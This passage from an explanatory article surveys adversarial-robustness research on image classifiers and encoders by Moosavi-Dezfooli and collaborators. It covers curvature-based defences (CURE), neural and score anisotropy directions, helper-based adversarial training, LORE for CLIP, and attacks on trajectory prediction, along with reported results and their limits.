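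On LeNet, the sign alone was right for 97% of the original images and 96% of the perturbed ones. (The preprint's table swaps the two signs given in its text.) On ImageNet, the detector reached more than 95% accuracy with GoogLeNet at the best threshold. It also recovered the original label of a perturbed image in 92% of cases for GoogLeNet, 88% for CaffeNet and 74% for VGG-19. These perturbations came from DeepFool and were therefore very small. When Fawzi and colleagues made them two or five times larger, accuracy fell, so the method is of little use on its own against an attacker who accepts a somewhat larger change. They proposed combining it with other detectors, which perform worst on very small perturbations.

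Attackers can also exploit flat boundaries. In *SparseFool* (2018), Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard replace the boundary near an image with a flat surface, making it easy to work out which few pixels to change. On ImageNet, the attack altered 0.21% of the pixels on average, according to *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (2022). In *GeoDA* (2020), Rahmati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attack a model that returns only its top label. Because they treat the boundary as nearly flat, they can use their few queries to estimate a single direction, the boundary's normal.

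### CURE: training for lower curvature

If curvature makes networks vulnerable, reducing it should make them more robust. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, including Jonathan Uesato of DeepMind, tested this in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (2018), presented at CVPR in 2019. They looked mainly at the curvature of the loss, which measures how wrong the network's scores are for the true label and is what training tries to reduce. The loss and the decision boundary are different surfaces, and the thesis includes examples of strongly curved functions with perfectly flat boundaries. The experiments therefore have to support the assumption that findings about the loss's curvature also apply to the boundary's.

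They began with adversarial training. Fine-tuning a ResNet-18 on images perturbed by DeepFool flattened its decision boundaries and sharply reduced the curvature of its loss near test images. Before fine-tuning, the network kept 38.0% accuracy under the one-step fast gradient sign method but only 0.2% under 20 steps of PGD, the usual multi-step attack. Afterwards, the figures were 61.0% and 56.9%. The network had become more robust to both attacks, but the one-step attack was now almost as effective as PGD, because a single step is enough to follow a nearly linear loss.

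A short calculation shows why curvature matters. Suppose the loss must rise by $c$ before the label changes, and that it has slope $g$ and curvature $\nu$ in the direction of the attack. The distance $\alpha$ to the boundary then satisfies $g\alpha + \tfrac{1}{2}\nu\alpha^2 = c$, so

$$\alpha = \frac{g}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{1 + \frac{2\nu c}{g^2}} - 1\right).$$

With $g = c = 1$, the distance is 1 if the loss is linear and 0.5 if $\nu = 4$. The paper proves that in many dimensions this expression, with the gradient's length as $g$ and the largest curvature as $\nu$, is a lower bound on the size of the smallest perturbation, as long as a quadratic function approximates the loss well. The bound is exact if the gradient points in the direction of greatest curvature. On CIFAR-10, the cosine of the angle between these directions was 0.43 before fine-tuning and 0.90 after it, compared with about 0.02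 for two random directions.

Their method, CURE (short for curvature regularization), penalizes curvature directly. A straight loss has the same gradient everywhere, so a change in the gradient over a short step reveals a bend. CURE adds the squared size of this change to the training loss:

$$L_r = \|\nabla \ell(x + hz) - \nabla \ell(x)\|_2^2.$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss, $h$ is the step length, and $z$ is the direction that changes every pixel value by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of the gradient. The researchers check only this direction because the loss curves strongly in only a few directions, and the gradient tends to point along them. They fine-tune an already trained network for 20 passes through the data. Each penalty takes two gradient computations, whereas adversarial training with a strong attack takes around ten.

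The table shows the paper's CIFAR-10 results. The attack is 20-step PGD, which can change each pixel value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

| Network and images | Normal training | CURE | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, clean | 94.9% | 81.2% | 79.4% |
| ResNet-18, attacked | 0.0% | 36.3% | 43.7% |
| WideResNet, clean | 94.6% | 83.1% | 87.3% |
| WideResNet, attacked | 0.0% | 41.4% | 45.8% |

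Moosavi-Dezfooli describes CURE's robustness as "on par with" adversarial training in the abstracts of both the thesis and the paper. These figures do not quite support that. Under attack, CURE is 7.4 percentage points behind on ResNet-18 and 4.4 behind on WideResNet. On clean images, it is slightly better on ResNet-18 but 4.2 points worse on WideResNet. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, CURE's accuracy is 28.4% under attack and 91.1% on clean images, compared with 33% and 93% for adversarial training. Later in the paper, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call the results "slightly worse" and suggest that the penalty misses finer effects of adversarial training or that they chose its settings poorly.

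The results support the curvature explanation more strongly than they support CURE as a method. CURE never trains on adversarial images, yet its accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 is 83% to 90% of that achieved by adversarial training. Lower curvature therefore seems to be a large part of why adversarial training works, and not just a side effect.

A defence can also look robust because of gradient masking, where the attacker can't get useful gradients even though adversarial examples still exist. To check for this, the researchers first attacked the WideResNet with 40 or 100 steps of PGD instead of 20, and accuracy fell only from 41.4% to 41.1%. They then used SPSA, which probes the network with random changes instead of using its gradients. If the gradients had been misleading, SPSA should have found more failures than PGD, but accuracy under SPSA was higher, at 44.5%.

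An independent test also showed that CURE made networks robust, though less so than adversarial training did. Croce and Hein (2020) introduced AutoAttack in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* and ran it on about 50 published models. The two CURE networks' accuracy under attack fell to 38.5% and 33.7%, which is 2.9 and 2.6 points below the published figures. The best-known adversarially trained model lost 3.0 points and ended at 44.0%, 5.5 points above CURE's larger network. Thirteen of the 49 non-randomized models lost more than 10 points, and several fell almost to zero.

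CURE's inventors hoped to use it to train provably robust networks, but it gives no guarantee of robustness because it measures curvature only at training images and in one direction. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) has a similar aim, and its method calculates, layer by layer, an upper limit on a network's curvature over the whole input space and penalizes that limit during training.

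## Research at ETH Zurich, Imperial College London and Apple

By the end of his doctorate, Moosavi-Dezfooli was using adversarial perturbations mainly to study how neural networks work. He argued for this approach in *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, a 2021 survey article written with Guillermo Ortiz-Jiménez, Apostolos Modas and Frossard. The four object to the common, pessimistic view of adversarial examples as merely a security problem, and they also cover uses of adversarial robustness outside security.

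In much of his later research, he has studied which patterns an architecture learns easily, and why. He has also kept working on defences meant to make networks robust while losing less accuracy on ordinary images.

### Neural anisotropy directions

An architecture's inductive bias is its tendency to learn some patterns more readily than others, before it sees any data. Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Anisotropy Directions*, measured this tendency with a task that should be trivial. Each input is a grey image of 32 by 32 pixels, written as a vector with 1,024 entries:

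$$x = \epsilon\,y\,v + w.$$

Here $y$ is the class, either $+1$ or $-1$, $v$ is a fixed vector of length 1, and $w$ is random noise at right angles to $v$. Anyone who knows $v$ can therefore identify the class without error, but a network has to find $v$ from examples. In the main experiment, $\epsilon$ was 1 and the noise had a standard deviation of 3 in every direction at right angles to $v$, so the noise in a typical image was about 96 times as long as the signal.

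The researchers repeated the task for many choices of $v$, each a wave pattern with a single frequency, with 10,000 training images each time. Logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, always succeeded on new images. LeNet, VGG, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 succeeded only for some frequencies. Even when they failed on new images, all of them except LeNet classified nearly every training image correctly, so they had fitted the noise.

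Much of this bias comes from pooling layers, which shrink an image by merging neighbouring values. Without pooling, the networks did about equally well at all frequencies. Removing pooling technically increases a network's capacity, yet test accuracy rose, so excess complexity alone can't explain the failures. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues describe two ways a layer can favour some directions. Pooling mixes frequencies, which buries some signals in the noise of others. Even when a layer loses no information, gradient descent can take much longer to learn from some directions.

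Wave patterns are only a convenient choice, and an architecture may favour quite different directions. The neural anisotropy directions (NADs) of an architecture are a complete set of perpendicular directions, ranked by how readily the network separates classes along them. To estimate them, the researchers generated many untrained copies of a network with random weights $\theta$, computed the gradient of the output $f_\theta$ with respect to the input for each, and averaged the outer products:

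$$G = \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\nabla_x f_\theta(x)\,\nabla_x f_\theta(x)^\top\big].$$

For any direction $v$, $v^\top G v$ is the average squared rate at which the output changes along $v$. Suppose an image has only two pixels, and the gradient is $(3, 1)$ for half of the random networks and $(3, -1)$ for the other half. Then $G$ has 9 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Its eigenvectors, the directions it stretches without turning, are the two pixel axes, and the eigenvalues 9 and 1 are the average squared rates of change along them. The estimated NADs are the eigenvectors of $G$, ordered from the largest eigenvalue to the smallest.

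The argument for this method starts with the smallest possible task, telling one point $x$ from another point $x + v$. The difference between the two outputs is roughly $v^\top \nabla_x f_\theta(x)$, and Markov's inequality limits how often it can be large:

$$\mathbb{P}\big((v^\top \nabla_x f_\theta(x))^2 \geq \eta\big) \leq \frac{v^\top G v}{\eta}.$$

If the eigenvalue is 1, for example, at most 1% of random networks can have a squared response of 100 or more. Few settings of the weights then separate the two points clearly, and those settings are hard to find by training. This is only an upper bound, so it explains why directions with small eigenvalues are hard to learn but does not prove that directions with large ones are easy.

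When the researchers used the estimated NADs as $v$ in experiments, test accuracy fell steadily from the first direction to the last. The drop was sharpest for ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121, the two networks that do best on photographs.

They also tested whether the directions matter for real images. They altered every CIFAR-10 training image slightly along two neighbouring NADs, so that the alteration alone revealed the class. When they used early NADs, a ResNet-18 learned to rely on the alteration and did very badly on unaltered test images. When they used late ones, it ignored the alteration and classified the test images almost as well as usual. They also rotated the whole dataset so that the content along the first NAD moved to the last, and so on. The rotation loses no information and the networks still fitted the training images, but their test accuracy was much lower. The researchers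 conclude that years of trial and error have given image networks a bias that suits natural photographs.

More data can overcome the bias, at least in the synthetic task, where a ResNet-18 with enough training images learned every direction. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues caution that their results mostly concern classes that a flat boundary separates perfectly, with no mislabelled examples. They also warn that attackers could use NADs to build stronger attacks.

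### The geometric invariance hypothesis

Movahedi and colleagues extended this work to curved boundaries and examined what happens to $G$ during training. They call $G$ the average geometry of an architecture and average it over random inputs as well as random weights.

Their opening example has two classes that form concentric circles. The circles lie in a plane within a high-dimensional space whose other dimensions contain only noise. A wide enough multilayer perceptron (MLP), a plain network without convolution or pooling, learns the circular boundary whichever plane the circles are in. A standard ResNet-18 rarely learns it when the plane is chosen at random.

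The researchers then chose two planes that share a first axis, along which the ResNet's average geometry is large. Along the second axis, it is large in one plane and small in the other. When it was large along both axes, the network found the circular boundary from every random start. When it was small along the second, the network missed the signal along that axis, fitted noise in other dimensions to get the training examples right, and failed on new data. One good axis is not enough to separate the classes because, along a single axis, many points of the outer circle fall in the same range as the inner one.

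The explanation involves the data covariance $S$, which measures how much the training data vary in each direction. For a wide MLP with one hidden layer, Movahedi and colleagues prove that the average geometry at first changes in proportion to $S$. For a simple linear convolutional network with pooling, the change is proportional to $GSG$, and they conjecture that this holds for networks in general. If $G$ has eigenvalues 1 and 0.01 and the data vary equally in both directions, then $GSG$ has eigenvalues 1 and 0.0001, so the geometry changes 10,000 times more slowly in the second direction. According to the geometric invariance hypothesis, this continues throughout training, so the network's geometry hardly changes in directions where $G$ was small at the start. An MLP has no such directions because its $G$ is a multiple of the identity matrix.

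To test the consequences, they relabelled CIFAR-10 images according to their content along one chosen direction, using a linear, quadratic or sinusoidal rule. LeNet, ResNet-18 and a vision transformer all learned the training labels perfectly, but their test accuracy fell as the eigenvalue for that direction became smaller, and fell more abruptly for the more complicated rules.

Another experiment qualifies the common view that networks learn the simplest available pattern. The researchers gave networks data with both a linear clue and a circular one, either of which could identify the class. The networks used the linear clue when it lay along a direction with a large eigenvalue. As the eigenvalue shrank, they relied more on the circular clue, although it is more complex.

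The hypothesis has a practical use, but so far the gain is small. The researchers ranked CIFAR-10 images by how well they align with $G$ and discarded the lowest-ranked ones. A ResNet-18 trained on the remaining half reached 73.2% accuracy, compared with 71.8% when they discarded images at random. When they kept a tenth of the images, the accuracies were 54.4% and 52.4%, respectively.

Movahedi and colleagues acknowledge that their theory covers only simple networks with one or two hidden layers. Their experiments used small images and networks with a few million parameters, and for real images they removed the normalization layers that such networks usually have. They make no claims about large pretrained models.

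### Score anisotropy directions

Floros and colleagues took the idea from classifiers to diffusion models in their ICML paper of 2026. At each step of removing noise, a diffusion model estimates the score, which is the gradient of the logarithm of the image's probability density. It points in the direction in which the image becomes more probable fastest. The network's output $F_\theta(x, \sigma)$ at noise level $\sigma$ is therefore already a gradient, so the average geometry becomes

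$$G = \mathbb{E}\big[F_\theta(x,\sigma)\,F_\theta(x,\sigma)^\top\big].$$

Its eigenvectors are the proposed score anisotropy directions (SADs), but the order is reversed here, so the directions with the smallest eigenvalues are the easiest to model. The researchers argue that realistic images form a thin region within the space of all possible images. Moving within this region changes the probability only a little, whereas leaving it changes the probability sharply. A small eigenvalue means that the probability implied by an untrained network tends to change little along that direction, which suits data that vary along it.

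They also analysed a linear model. Training on random batches makes the weights fluctuate around the best solution. In this model, the variance of the training steps at that solution in each direction is proportional to that direction's eigenvalue, so the solution is more stable in directions with small eigenvalues.

The first experiments used 16-by-16-pixel images that varied along a single direction. Both a convolutional U-Net and a transformer generated images that matched the true distribution best along directions with small eigenvalues and worst along those with large ones. The difficult directions for the U-Net were low frequencies, which is surprising because networks usually learn these more easily.

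For real images, the researchers rotated the data before training so that the directions of greatest variation lined up with the smallest eigenvalues. On MNIST, CelebA-HQ (photographs of faces) and CIFAR-10, the rotation brought the distribution of generated images closer to the real one. Without it, many of the MNIST samples contained no digit. When the researchers aligned the directions of greatest variation with the largest eigenvalues instead, the model produced too many images of the digit 1.

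The result seems to contradict the earlier work, in which classifiers did best along directions with large eigenvalues. But a classifier must respond to changes along the direction that separates the classes, while a diffusion model must allow changes along the directions in which real images vary. Floros and colleagues do not consider the two settings directly comparable and leave the contrast to future research. They tested only small models and note that other influences, such as explicit regularization, could outweigh the architecture's bias. They also do not expect their distance measure to reflect how good the images look.

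### Helper examples

Adversarial training lowers accuracy on ordinary images, a loss that some researchers think is unavoidable. Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli found that this training increases the margin, the distance from an image to the decision boundary, more than necessary along certain adversarial directions. Their paper, *Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-Off*, presented at ICLR in 2022, attributes part of the loss to this excess. If the boundary moves too far from one class, it can cut into the space that images of another class occupy.

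Their method, helper-based adversarial training (HAT), adds training examples that keep the decision boundary from moving too far from each image. For each image $x$, the algorithm finds an adversarial perturbation $\delta$ as usual and then doubles it. According to *HALO* (2025), the helper example $x + 2\delta$ gets the label $\tilde y$ that a non-robust network assigns to $x + \delta$. This label is typically wrong for the original image. If $\delta$ changes pixel values by up to 8, the network learns to keep the correct label at a distance of 8 and to switch to $\tilde y$ by 16.

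*Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* (2022) classes HAT as a variation of TRADES, an earlier form of adversarial training. The quantity to minimize is

$$\ell(f(x), y) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x+\delta)\big) + \gamma\,\ell(f(x+2\delta), \tilde y).$$

The first term rewards accuracy on the original image. The second penalizes differences between the predicted probabilities before and after the attack. The third is the helper term. The weights $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set the balance among the three terms.

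HAT reduced the trade-off between accuracy and robustness but did not remove it. It improved accuracy on clean images while keeping robustness similar to that of TRADES. *Revisiting the Trade-off between Accuracy and Robustness via Weight Distribution of Filters* (2023) reports that a ResNet-18 trained with HAT scored 84.9% on clean images and 49.1% under AutoAttack, while a larger WideResNet scored 86.1% and 51.8%. A competing design from the same paper reached 93.1% on clean images but only 44.6% under AutoAttack.

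### LORE

By 2025 many systems used a pretrained encoder such as CLIP instead of an image classifier trained from scratch. CLIP converts images and captions into vectors called embeddings, and it classifies an image by finding the caption with the most similar embedding. This lets it recognize classes it wasn't specifically trained on, which is called zero-shot classification. CLIP is also easy to attack. In tests by Khodabandeh and colleagues, it classified 59.8% of ImageNet images correctly, but none when an attack could change each pixel value by 1 on the 0 to 255 scale.

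FARE, published by Schlarmann and colleagues in 2024, makes the encoder more robust without labels by fine-tuning it to keep the embedding of an attacked image close to the embedding that the original CLIP gave the clean image. However, the embeddings of clean images can also drift during fine-tuning, and accuracy then drops, especially early in training and with strong attacks.

LORE, short for Lagrangian-Optimized Robust Embeddings, keeps FARE's objective and adds a limit on that drift. If $\phi_{\theta_0}$ is the original encoder and $\phi_\theta$ the new one, the problem is

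$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \leq \varepsilon} \|\phi_\theta(x+\delta) - \phi_{\theta_0}(x)\|_2^2\Big]$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \|\phi_\theta(x) - \phi_{\theta_0}(x)\|_2^2 \leq \rho\,\|\phi_{\theta_0}(x)\|_2^2 \quad \text{for almost every } x.$$

The parameter $\rho$ limits how far the embedding of a clean image may move. With $\rho = 0.1$, the limit is 32% of the embedding's original length. A larger $\rho$ allows more robustness but preserves less of CLIP's accuracy.

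Networks cannot easily satisfy such a constraint exactly, so LORE turns it into a penalty. A small separate network sets the weight of the penalty for each image. The algorithm updates this network after every few updates of the encoder, raising the weight for images whose embeddings have moved too far and lowering it for the others.

The table shows average accuracy on 13 zero-shot datasets for a CLIP encoder fine-tuned on ImageNet. The number after each method is the largest change to a pixel value during training, and the last two columns give the limit for the test attack.

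| Encoder | Clean images | Attack limit 1 | Attack limit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 64.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| FARE, 1 | 60.0% | 35.6% | 1.8% |
| LORE, 1 | 60.5% | 38.7% | 3.0% |
| FARE, 2 | 54.1% | 39.4% | 9.4% |
| LORE, 2 | 57.0% | 42.5% | 10.8% |
| FARE, 4 | 44.7% | 37.2% | 18.2% |
| LORE, 4 | 50.2% | 42.2% | 22.5% |

LORE does better than FARE in every comparison here, and its advantage on clean images grows with the strength of the training attack. The difference was even larger for DINOv2, another pretrained encoder. After training with a limit of 8, its smallest version had 75.1% accuracy on clean ImageNet images with LORE and 55.1% with FARE. When the same encoder was trained with a limit of 4, however, FARE was slightly ahead under attacks of size 2 and 4.

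Khodabandeh and colleagues describe the loss of clean accuracy as "minimal", which is fair compared with FARE but not with the original CLIP. The most robust version in the table loses 13.8 points on average. On EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, its accuracy falls from 46.1% to 17.7%. On PCAM, a set of tissue images in two classes, it scores 50.0% on clean images and about the same under attack. This is no better than guessing, so the PCAM result is not evidence of robustness.

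The researchers also acknowledge that LORE depends on the quality of the original encoder, that the network that sets the penalties is a heuristic, and that the method solves the constrained problem only approximately.

### Adversarial training in 2026

Adversarial training remains a standard defence for image classifiers, and researchers are still trying to reduce the accuracy lost by using it. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) reports gains of a typical size. On CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, a WideResNet trained with its method, HICAT, reached 56.2% accuracy, compared with 54.5% for an earlier method, DHAT. On ImageNet, HICAT improved a vision transformer's accuracy by 1.3 points under attack and 1.2 points on clean images.

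Training at larger scale has improved robustness more. In 2024 Bartoldson and colleagues reached 74% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 by training much larger networks with many artificially generated images. They predicted that accuracy under attack would level off at around 90% with further scaling, partly because some attacks change an image so much that people no longer recognize its original class. The 74% is far below the roughly 95% that ordinary networks achieve on clean CIFAR-10 images, and it applies only to small changes in pixel values.

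### Predicting the paths of cars and pedestrians

Moosavi-Dezfooli has also worked with Alexandre Alahi's group at EPFL to apply adversarial methods to self-driving cars, one of the uses he named in his thesis. A self-driving car has to predict where other vehicles will go. For *Vehicle trajectory prediction works, but not everywhere*, presented at CVPR in 2022, the researchers altered the shape of the road in benchmark scenes while keeping it physically plausible. In more than 60% of the scenes, they found a change that made the models predict that a vehicle would leave the road.

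*Certified Human Trajectory Prediction*, presented at CVPR in 2025, calculates guaranteed bounds on how far a pedestrian's predicted path can move if the observed path contains errors up to a given size. CURE provides no such guarantee. Guarantees of this kind usually make predictions less accurate, so the researchers first used a diffusion model to remove noise from the observed path.
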